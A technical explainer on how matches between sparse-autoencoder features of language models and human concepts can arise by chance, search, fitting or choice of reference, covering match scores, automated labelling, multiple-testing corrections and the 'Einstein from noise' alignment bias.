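# Spurious matches between learned AI features and human concepts: how they arise and how to detect them

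## How a learned feature is matched to a concept

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the calculations inside it. Much of their work consists of attaching meanings to parts of the network. For example, a researcher notices that a component becomes active on contracts and court judgments, and labels it "legal text". The evidence for the label is usually a match score, a number that measures how well the component agrees with the concept. This score can be high even when nothing in the network deserves the label. A match is spurious when its score comes from chance, a fitted transformation or the choice of comparison, rather than from the property the researcher claims the model has.

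### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them layer by layer. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, but most neurons become active in several unrelated contexts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if it gives each property its own direction in the space of activations and only a few properties are present at a time. A direction is a fixed pattern across the 2,304 numbers, and the amount of that pattern in an activation is the strength of the property. In this report, a feature is any direction or unit that somebody has extracted from activations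 and thinks may carry meaning.

The usual tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

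where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is its strength on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Almost all of the $z_j$ are zero. A feature "fires" on an input when its $z_j$ is above zero. For Gemma-2-2B Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of dimensions, of which between 80 and 320 fire on a typical token. The classic training objective is

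$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises firing too much, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Neither term refers to human concepts. Researchers hope that the directions which reconstruct activations sparsely are the ones the model uses, but on artificial data with known directions, Korznikov and colleagues found that several kinds of SAE reconstructed well and still missed most of those directions. Researchers assign the meaning a feature has in a published result after training, by matching the feature to a concept.

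### The steps of a match

Matching begins with a set of candidate features: one neuron, one layer, or all 73,728 features of an SAE. The researcher then picks a reference, meaning whatever the features will face in the comparison. Often this is a list of concepts (properties that people can name and label) together with a dataset that carries the labels, though it can also be a hypothesised structure or the features of another model. Next comes a score for every pair of feature and concept, and the best pair wins. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the whole procedure in one line:

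$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $f$ is the feature, $C$ the list of concepts, $D_{\text{probe}}$ the dataset and $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}$ the match score computed on that dataset. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) search in the opposite direction, fixing the concept and looking for the feature that fits it best. Both searches always return a best match. If nothing in the list describes the feature, the researcher still gets the highest-scoring concept, and only the size of the score hints that the match is poor.

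Before scoring, many studies fit an alignment map, a transformation whose parameters the researcher adjusts until the activations agree with the reference as well as possible. The map can be a rotation that brings one network's activations onto another's, or a probe, which is a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from the activations. Other methods allow milder adjustments. For example, Klotz and colleagues also let a small coalition of features match a concept together, because one concept may be spread over several features. In photographs of birds, "striped belly" may be divided between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies.

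### Match scores

Most match scores compare a feature's activations with a concept's labels over the same inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that 19 published evaluation methods reduce to this comparison and differ in the formula, the source of the labels, the unit of comparison (a token, a pixel or a whole input) and the dataset.

In an invented example, a dataset holds 10,000 passages, of which 100 are legal. A feature fires on 150 passages, 60 of them legal. This gives 60 true positives (TP), 90 false positives (FP), where the feature fires on non-legal text, and 40 false negatives (FN), where it does not fire on legal text. The other 9,810 passages are not legal, and the feature does not fire on them.

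| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.40 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.48 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.32 |
| Enrichment | precision / share of all inputs with the concept | 40 |
| AUROC | chance that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it (ties count half) | 0.80 |
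| Pearson correlation | covariance of activation and label / product of their standard deviations | 0.48 |

Precision, recall, F1 and IoU need binary activations, so the researcher must choose a threshold. Klotz and colleagues count any value above zero as firing; other studies count only the top few per cent. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and correlation normally use the full activation strengths, but their values in the table are based on binary activations to make the arithmetic easy to follow. The table treats the feature as a predictor of the concept, while Oikarinen and colleagues do the reverse. This swaps precision and recall, so their "recall" is the table's precision. F1 and IoU are the same under both conventions.

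Of these scores, enrichment makes a match look strongest. Legal text is 40 times more common among the firings of the feature above than in the dataset as a whole, but most of those firings are on something else. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which tests how far such scores support the claims based on them, counts a feature as enriched when this ratio is above four.

AUROC is also less informative when a concept is rare. If the feature also fired on another 100 non-legal passages, precision would drop from 0.40 to 0.24 and F1 from 0.48 to 0.34, but AUROC would only drop from 0.80 to 0.79, because there are 9,900 non-legal passages in total. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for this kind of problem. They took a concept that described a neuron well and randomly deleted half of its positive labels, then in a separate run added random positive labels until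 there were twice as many. A usable score should fall both times. Of 18 metrics, only F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and the cosine between the two columns passed both checks. AUROC failed one of them whichever way round they computed it. They note that passing is a low bar, because the checks only test whether a score is sensitive to labels that are too broad or too narrow, and a match can go wrong in other ways.

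Cosine similarity also has a second use, in which no labelled data enter the final comparison. If the reference supplies a direction $\mathbf{f}$ (from a probe, say, or from another SAE trained on the same activations), one can compare it directly with a feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$\cos(\mathbf{f}, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\langle \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{d}_j\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert}$$

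The value is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Researchers typically report the maximum over all $j$, which again means searching for the best pair.

### Labels written by a language model

Nobody can read through 73,728 features by hand, so a language model now does much of the labelling. The standard procedure originated in OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher.

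Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs. They record where each feature fires over 10 million tokens of text. An explainer model receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature. A scorer model then uses the description, without the activations, to predict where the feature fires. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced, it predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones where the feature fires. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the same descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.69,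 against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection) and cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

In automatic labelling, the explainer writes the description that a feature is matched to during the search, so the wording depends on which snippets it saw. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers uses of "stop" where the feature doesn't fire, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the firings after "won't". Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest firings tend to be too narrow. Testing them only on strong firings makes them look more accurate than they are.

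A scorer's apparent accuracy also depends on the mix of test passages. Paulo and colleagues compared designs on 100 firing and 100 silent examples per feature, although a typical SAE feature fires in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a scorer recognises 90% of the firing examples and wrongly accepts 10% of the silent ones. On the balanced test, nine out of ten examples it accepts are real firings. In ordinary text, with one firing per 10,000 contexts, fewer than one in a thousand would be. This is one reason to adjust F1 for how often each feature fires, as *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-2 labels for the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own assessment, and found that even these were far from faithful predictions of when the neurons fire.

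### Four claims behind one label

The claim "Feature 4,112 is a legal-text feature" (the number is invented) can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be weak evidence for another.

A match may mean that the feature is associated with legal text in this dataset. A researcher can show this by testing the feature on labelled passages that were not used to choose it. Yan and colleagues give error bounds for the measured precision. With 150 firings, the true precision of the invented feature lies within about 0.11 of the measured 0.40 with 95% confidence, if the researcher chose the feature and concept in advance.

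A stronger reading of a match is that the association exceeds chance. Testing this requires comparing the score with the best score the search would have found if the features and labels were unrelated. Researchers can estimate that baseline by repeating the entire search on a null model, a version of the data, features or network that lacks the claimed relation but keeps other properties.

A researcher may instead claim that the network learned something about law during training, and that this produced the feature. Beating shuffled labels does not establish this. Legal passages are full of words such as "plaintiff" that are rare elsewhere, and a network with random weights still computes different activations for different words. An SAE trained on those activations could contain a "plaintiff" feature, which would match "legal text" well above chance. Testing the claim therefore requires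 a comparison with the same pipeline run on a randomised model. This test is demanding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reported similar average labelling scores for trained and random networks in many settings.

People usually care most about whether the model uses the feature when it handles legal text. Activations alone cannot show this, because later layers may ignore the property that a feature tracks or use it for something else. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. Finding out requires an intervention, such as subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation and checking whether the model gets worse at legal text in particular. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*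 reports such a test on small Pythia language models, with particular next tokens as the concepts. Removing a strongly enriched feature hurt prediction of its own concept more than prediction elsewhere in 45% of the cases that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. Enrichment is therefore informative but a poor substitute for the intervention, although in some of the other 55% the effect may have been too weak for the test to detect.

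The four claims do not follow from one another in order. A "plaintiff" feature that would exist without any training may still contribute to the trained model's predictions. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A low match score for that feature would be a failure of the labelling method, and the feature would still matter.

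### Search, fitting and the choice of reference

Searching many pairs for the best match can produce spurious matches. Comparing 73,728 features with 1,000 concepts gives about 74 million scores, and the best of them is high even if every pair is unrelated. The bound of Yan and colleagues shows the effect on a small scale. If the researcher picks the best of 1,000 concepts for the invented feature, the margin of 0.11 on its precision grows to 0.19. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs match concepts better as they get larger, so they subtract the untrained score.

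Fitting can also produce a spurious match, because an alignment map with enough free parameters can create the agreement it is meant to detect. With 2,304 numbers per activation and 1,000 labelled passages, a linear probe can generally reproduce any set of labels on those passages, even labels assigned by coin flips.

The effect of the choice of reference is harder to notice, since the score may be accurate and hold up on new data of the same kind. A match depends on the concepts and data used as the reference, so changing either can change the answer even when the network stays the same. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets and is tested on six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. By IoU, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. If "pet" is removed from the list of concepts, "dog" becomes the best match. If the cat picture is removed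 instead, "dog" and "pet" tie at 1, because both labels then fit the same pictures. Yan and colleagues give an example where the mistake would hurt someone. A neuron in a model that reads chest X-rays is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to markings that particular hospitals put on their images. If those hospitals also supply most of the images showing lung opacity, the score will be high on any images from the same collection, so testing on more of them will not expose the error.

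## Chance matches from searching many features

The best score in a large search is high even when no feature is related to the concept. This score depends on the number of features and dimensions, and for cosine similarity it can be found with a short calculation.

### The highest cosine among random directions

Take a fixed direction, such as a probe for legal text, and $N$ feature directions that point at random in $d$ dimensions. Most of them are nearly perpendicular to the fixed one, because a space with many dimensions has far more room for perpendicular directions than for aligned ones. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the cosine $\rho$ between two random directions, and by symmetry it stays the same when one of them is fixed:

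$$g(\rho) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

The chance $P$ that one random direction has a cosine above $t$ is the area under this curve from $t$ to 1. Two approximations make it easy to compute. For large $d$, the ratio of gamma functions is close to $\sqrt{d/2}$. And because the curve falls steeply, nearly all of the area lies just above $t$, so the integral of $(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ is about $(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}/(t(d-1))$. Multiplying the pieces together gives

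$$P \approx \frac{(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{t\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

On average, $N \cdot P$ of the $N$ random features have a cosine above $t$. Solving $N \cdot P = 1$ for $t$ gives a typical cosine for the best match. This is too low for a significance threshold, since the best of $N$ independent features exceeds it 63% of the time. Solving $N \cdot P = 0.05$ gives a threshold that the best match exceeds by chance about 5% of the time. The values below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

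| Features $N$ | Dimensions $d$ | Typical best cosine ($N \cdot P = 1$) | 5% threshold ($N \cdot P = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 2,304 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 65,536 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The first row describes a large SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The second row uses 3,200 features, the number of known features in the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues. The third row keeps the large SAE but reduces its directions to 50 dimensions. With so few dimensions, a cosine that would be overwhelming evidence of a real match in the first row could easily arise by chance.

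The typical best cosine depends much less on the number of features than on the number of dimensions. Using 16 times as many features (about a million) would raise it only from 0.087 to 0.099 in the first row. Dividing the number of dimensions by four roughly doubles it.

The same formula covers correlations, because a Pearson correlation is the cosine between two columns of numbers after subtracting their means. The dimension is then the number of inputs minus one. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) discusses a dataset with the activity of 47,292 gene probes in only 90 people. By the formula, if all the probes were independent and unrelated to the gene of interest, the best of them would still typically reach a correlation of about 0.43, positive or negative. In the paper, a regression selected 25 probes, and its fitted values correlated at 0.92 with the gene. The paper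 notes that this figure means little until it is compared with the best fit that 25 of 47,292 unrelated probes could achieve. That chance level rises quickly with the number of variables combined, so spurious matches are a greater risk when a concept is matched to a combination of features than to a single one.

### Effective dimension

The activations of Gemma-2-2B don't spread evenly over their 2,304 dimensions. In language models, a small number of directions usually carry most of the variance, and features that an SAE learned in order to reconstruct activations tend to lean towards them. The effective dimension measures how many directions the data really use. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, a common definition is

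$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ equals $d$ when all directions have equal variance, and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. If 40 directions share 90% of the variance equally and the other 2,264 share the rest, the effective dimension is about 49.

This definition suits the problem because it predicts the typical cosine between random vectors. Two independent random vectors with these variances have a dot product with variance $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, and each has a squared length of about $\sum_i \lambda_i$, so their squared cosine is typically around $1/d_{\text{eff}}$, compared with $1/d$ for directions that point uniformly at random. Replacing $d$ with $d_{\text{eff}}$ in the formula gives a rough chance level for real activations. The third row of the table uses this substitution.

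The formula's estimate is rough, and probably too low where it matters. If one direction is much stronger than the others, some random vectors will lie almost entirely along it and match one another very closely, more often than the formula predicts. A constant offset shared by all activations has the same effect unless the researcher subtracts it first. A safer method is to draw random vectors with the same variances as the activations and measure the best cosine directly. Drawing them uniformly from all 2,304 dimensions would set the threshold at 0.09, which features could exceed simply by lying where most of the activations lie.

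A small dataset lowers the dimension further, since $n$ activations can differ along at most $n-1$ directions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) evaluated features within groups of at most eleven similar prompts, so each group covered at most ten directions.

### False matches with labelled data

When researchers compare features with a set of labels, they often turn each score into a p-value, the probability that an unrelated feature would score at least as high. If an SAE has 16,384 features and none is related to a given concept, testing them all at p below 0.001 yields about 16 false matches (16,384 × 0.001). Testing 1,000 such concepts yields about 16,000. Correlation between features doesn't change these averages, but it makes false matches occur in clusters. If 50 features are near-copies, one coincidence produces 50 matches, and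 a researcher may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Even when some candidate features are real matches, chance matches can outnumber them. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE features to find topics that differ between groups of survey answers. In one example, 100 of 10,000 features truly differ. Testing each feature at the usual 5% level finds all 100 in the best case, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of the 595 reported discoveries are false.

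When a concept is rare, a single chance match can give a feature a high enrichment score (precision divided by base rate). In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 passages, a concept occurs in five, and each of 16,384 unrelated features fires on 20. About 1% of the features, or around 160, will fire on one of the five by chance. Each of these has a precision of 0.05 against a base rate of 0.0005, which is an enrichment of 100. If the concept occurred in 1,000 passages, enrichment could not exceed 10, and only about seven unrelated features would reach four, the threshold used in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. That paper screens out features whose concept is too infrequent.

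F1 has the same problem, though it is less severe. Suppose the concept and every feature each cover 100 of the 10,000 passages. The best match among 16,384 unrelated features then shares about seven passages with the concept, for an F1 of 0.07. If the concept and the features each cover only five passages, a single shared passage gives an F1 of 0.20, and about 40 features reach that score by chance. A ranking by F1 across many concepts will therefore favour rare concepts and rarely firing features, even when no feature is related to any concept.

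### Why the winning score shrinks

Selecting the highest-scoring feature also inflates the scores of real matches. If 1,000 features each have a true precision of 0.40 for legal text, and each is measured on 150 firings, the measured precisions will vary around 0.40 with a standard error of 0.04, and the highest will be about 0.53. The feature with that score just had the luckiest sample, and its precision on new passages will be around 0.40. If the features differ in quality, the top feature is probably a good one, but its score is still partly due to luck that won't repeat.

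Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) raised it as a problem for methods that explain a prediction by picking out the most important parts of the input. They proposed treating interpretation as multiple testing, with a controlled rate of false discoveries. They worked on inputs such as image regions and words, but a search through learned features needs the same care.

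### Testing the winner on new data

The simplest correction is to search for matching features on one part of the data and measure the best match on another. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on a further 1,755. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring features and 20% for testing the chosen features by intervention.

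If a researcher takes only one feature to the second test, correlation between the candidates doesn't matter. The data for the second test must still be independent of the data used in the search, because the original coincidence can repeat if passages from the same document, or near-duplicates, fall on both sides of the split. A researcher who takes 50 winners forward still runs 50 tests and must correct for them, and one who tries another feature on the same held-out set after each failure is searching again. If a concept is so rare that only five passages contain it, the split leaves only one or two of them for the second test.

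### Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction uses the full dataset for every test but requires stronger evidence for a match. To limit the chance of any false match across 16,384 tests to 5%, the researcher accepts only p-values below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. If the search also covers 1,000 concepts, the threshold is 1,000 times lower.

This guarantee holds under any correlation, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. However, the correction reduces power. If the 16,384 features are really 1,000 groups of near-copies, the correction should be for about 1,000 tests, but Bonferroni corrects for all 16,384. It also requires p-values that are accurate extremely far into the tail. Shuffling the labels N times can't produce a p-value below 1/(N + 1), so reaching this threshold takes about 330,000 shuffles.

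### False discovery rate control

A researcher who expects hundreds of real matches may accept a few false ones among them. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false matches among those reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share the researcher will tolerate. It then accepts the first $k$. In Carlson's example with 10,000 features, if all 100 real differences have tiny p-values and $q$ is 0.1, the procedure stops at a p-value of about 0.0011 and reports about 111 features, 11 of them false. Testing each at 5% produced 495 false ones.

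The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a high score for one unrelated feature never makes high scores for the others less likely. SAE features may violate this. In a TopK SAE, a fixed number of features fire on each token, so when one feature fires, fewer of the others can. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but it divides the target error rate $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is about 10 for $m = 16{,}384$ features. Burns and colleagues found in simulations that the ordinary procedure still controlled the error rate. Carlson prefers not to rely on that, because the dependence between SAE features is complicated and unknown.

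Guo and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure within each task, then remove the selected features and measure the effect on the model's output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the procedure selects 39 features. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changes the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raises it from 0.349 to 0.403. The example shows that a feature can have a small p-value for an association and almost no effect on the output. It doesn't show how often this happens, because they chose it after seeing the results.

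Knockoffs also control the FDR, and they explicitly model the correlations between features. Each feature gets an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the labels beyond what the originals carry. A classifier is then trained on the originals and copies together, and each original's importance to the classifier is compared with its copy's. The number of copies that exceed their originals by a given margin estimates how many unrelated originals exceed their copies by that margin.

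Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a small model, Pythia-70M, using 4,096 movie-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. Of the 32,768 SAE features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and 129 of those passed at an FDR of 0.1. His knockoffs assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution, but SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative, so the 10% limit on false discoveries is only as reliable as this approximation. The test measures whether a feature adds information that the other 511 lack, so a good sentiment feature can fail because a near-copy already supplies the same information. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the 383 rejected features carry noise or spurious patterns therefore doesn't follow.

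### Comparing the maximum with a distribution of maxima

The maximum statistic shows how high the best score in a search would be if no feature were related to the concept. The researcher scores all features and records the highest value, then shuffles the labels among the inputs, scores all features again and records the new highest value. Several hundred shuffles give a distribution of chance maxima. The p-value is the share of all maxima, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real one. Any other feature whose score exceeds 95% of the chance maxima also counts as a match, and the chance of even one false match stays at about 5%.

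The main advantage of shuffling the labels is that it accounts for correlations between features. The features themselves don't change, so near-copies remain near-copies and the maximum reflects the true amount of searching. This would be difficult to do with a formula. *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures* (2023) shows that even the shape of the distribution changes with the correlations between the variables, and Fan and colleagues used resampling for this reason.

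*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) applies the method to about 32,000 features of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. It compares 1,633 answers to introspective questions, all containing philosophical vocabulary, with 1,994 answers about practical tasks such as recipes. The largest difference in any feature's average activation between the two sets was 31.55. Over 200 shuffles, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p is just under 0.005.

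Chance doesn't explain a gap of that size under their shuffle, but the shuffle treats every answer as a separate observation. The answers came from 20 introspective and 20 practical prompts, with 100 answers to each, and answers to the same prompt resemble one another. Shuffling whole prompts would account for this and produce higher chance maxima. The observed difference is large enough that it may well still exceed them, but the quoted p-value assumes more independent evidence than 40 prompts provide. Their use of raw differences also favours features with large activations, because those features set the maxima that features with smaller activations have to exceed. Dividing each feature's difference by that feature's variability would reduce this bias.

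Carlson extends the idea for researchers who can tolerate a few false matches. He controls the probability of $k$ or more false matches, so he uses the distribution of the $k$-th highest chance score instead of the highest. He estimates the correlations from the data by resampling, and proves that the procedure works in large samples even when the features far outnumber the texts, provided $k$ stays small. With $k = 10$, a researcher can expect more discoveries than under Bonferroni and still have a 95% chance that at most nine of them are false.

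## How aligning noise to a template reproduces the template

Searching through features affects which result a researcher reports but leaves the data unchanged. Other analyses also change the data. The researcher shifts, rotates or flips each observation to match a reference, called a template, as closely as possible, then averages the adjusted observations and treats the average as a finding. Even if the observations are pure noise, the average resembles the template, and averaging more of them makes the resemblance closer.

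Structural biologists call this effect "Einstein from noise". They encountered it in cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), a technique for determining a protein's shape from a very large number of noisy images of frozen copies of it.

### The smallest case

Suppose the data are standard normal numbers (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the template is +1, and the researcher may only change signs. A value of −1.3 agrees better with +1 after a flip, so it becomes 1.3, while 0.4 stays as it is. Every adjusted value is positive, and the average tends to

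$$\mathbb{E}|z| = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

instead of 0. With −1 as the template, the same numbers would average about −0.80.

More data only bring the average closer to its biased value of 0.80. The average of 100 flipped values typically lies within 0.06 of that value, and the average of 10,000 within 0.006. This stability doesn't show that the estimate reflects something real, although researchers usually interpret stability that way.

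### Shifting noise to fit a portrait

The best-known version uses a picture of Einstein as the template. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse it mathematically. Each observation $n_i$ is a list of $d$ pixel values containing only Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The operation $\mathcal{T}_\ell$ shifts a list by $\ell$ places, and values pushed off one end re-enter at the other. For each observation, the researcher finds the shift at which the template $x$ fits best:

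$$\hat{R}_i = \underset{0 \le \ell < d}{\arg\max}\ \langle n_i, \mathcal{T}_\ell x\rangle$$

The researcher then undoes that shift and averages the $M$ results:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \mathcal{T}_{-\hat{R}_i}\, n_i$$

If the template has length 1, its inner product with the noise at any fixed shift is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For each image, the researcher keeps the shift with the largest of $d$ such inner products, which is nearly always positive. Averaging cancels noise that is positive as often as negative, but after alignment the inner product is positive in almost every image, so it remains in the average.

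Balanov and colleagues break the average into waves, its Fourier components. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie), and the phases largely determine where edges and contours appear. For a fixed number of pixels, the phases of the average converge to those of the template as $M$ grows, and their mean squared error falls as $1/M$. The proof requires white Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel, and a template that contains every wave except possibly the constant one. The magnitudes also converge to positive values, but these needn't be proportional to the template's. The average therefore shows Einstein's outline in the right place, but the balance between coarse and fine features may be wrong.

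In high dimensions the magnitudes come out right too. If $M$ goes to infinity first and $d$ afterwards, the output tends to the template multiplied by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d}$. This result has stricter conditions:

- The template has length 1 and a mean of zero.
- Its autocorrelation, which measures how much it resembles shifted copies of itself, falls faster than $1/\log d$.
- The magnitude of its strongest wave falls faster than $1/\sqrt{\log d}$.

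The factor $\sqrt{2\log d}$ is roughly the largest of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. It corresponds to the best chance score in a search through features, except that here the search is over shifts and is repeated for every image. Under these conditions, the squared phase error of a template wave $k$ with magnitude $|X[k]|$ is about $1/(4M|X[k]|^2\log d)$, so the strongest waves appear first as $M$ grows.

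A portrait meets the conditions only loosely, because a small shift barely changes it. Balanov and colleagues show with pictures of the letter A that adding a wider empty border spreads the picture's strength more evenly over the waves and makes the average of 100,000 aligned noise images correlate more strongly with the picture. They recommend smooth templates because sharp detail makes this bias worse.

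### Why more data strengthen the illusion

An idealised calculation shows how the portrait emerges. Take images of 10,000 pixels and a template whose shifted copies are all perpendicular to one another. The largest of 10,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.85 on average (the formula $\sqrt{2\log d}$ gives 4.29, because real maxima approach it slowly). The averaged image therefore has a component of about $3.85\sigma$ along the template, however many images went into it. The leftover noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/M}$, which shrinks as images are added. The cosine between the average and the template is then

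$$\cos \approx \frac{3.85}{\sqrt{3.85^2 + d/M}}$$

| Noise images $M$ | Cosine with the template |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 |

Without the alignment step, the cosine would typically be about 0.01 in every row. The bias is just as large with 100 images as with 100,000, but with 100 the leftover noise obscures it.

The resemblance doesn't depend on Gaussian noise. Pick any two shifts, and let $a$ and $b$ be the agreement of one noise image with the template at each of them. The best of all the shifts scores at least as high as the better of these two, and

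$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

If the noise averages to zero, so does the first term, while the second has a positive average whenever the two shifts can score differently. Balanov and colleagues give this bound, maximised over pairs of shifts, for zero-mean noise of essentially any distribution. The sign flip is the case $a = z$ and $b = -z$. Without Gaussian noise, the phases may not converge exactly. In their simulations with uniform and Poisson noise, the phase error stopped falling when the signal had eight entries, but with 1,024 entries it fell as $1/M$ again.

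Microscopists usually repeat the alignment many times, using each average as the next template. *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) studies a common form of this procedure, in which every image contributes at all shifts, weighted by how well each shift fits. With pure noise and unlimited data, the phases stay the same as those of the starting template. The magnitudes shrink slowly. After $T$ rounds, a wave that started with magnitude $|X|$ retains a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+2T|X|^2}$ of it. If the starting magnitude is 1, about 7% remains after 100 rounds, and the portrait would still be visible with the contrast turned up. With a limited number of images, the phases drift away from the template, so a long refinement can gradually lose the starting picture.

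### Rotations, and what a weak signal changes

Researchers often need to fit rotations, not just simple shifts. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, analyse the case where each observation is a cloud of numbered points, and each point corresponds to the template point with the same number. The researcher finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns each observation with the template (the orthogonal Procrustes problem), applies it, and averages the aligned observations. The observations may also lack a dimension, as flat images of a solid object do.

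Any template can be written as a product $U\Sigma V^\top$, its singular value decomposition. $U$ contains the template's principal axes, $\Sigma$ its extent along each axis (the singular values), and $V$ the pattern of the points along those axes. When the observations are pure Gaussian noise, Yin and Ling prove that the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat{A} = U\,\Sigma_{\text{noise}}\,V^\top$$

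with the same $U$ and $V$. Only the singular values can change, and every axis along which the template has some extent keeps a positive one. The expected output is therefore the template, stretched or squashed along its own axes. If the template extends equally along all the axes it uses, the output is an exact scaled copy. With one point in one dimension, the only possible adjustments are to keep the sign or flip it, and the formula gives $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ again.

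In the simulation, the template was a Mickey Mouse head made of 4,000 points in three dimensions. The head was visible in the average of about 10,000 aligned clouds of pure noise, with an alignment score of about 0.9 out of 1. The same happened when each noise cloud had only two dimensions. The number of noise clouds needed for a given score grew roughly in proportion to the number of points in the template.

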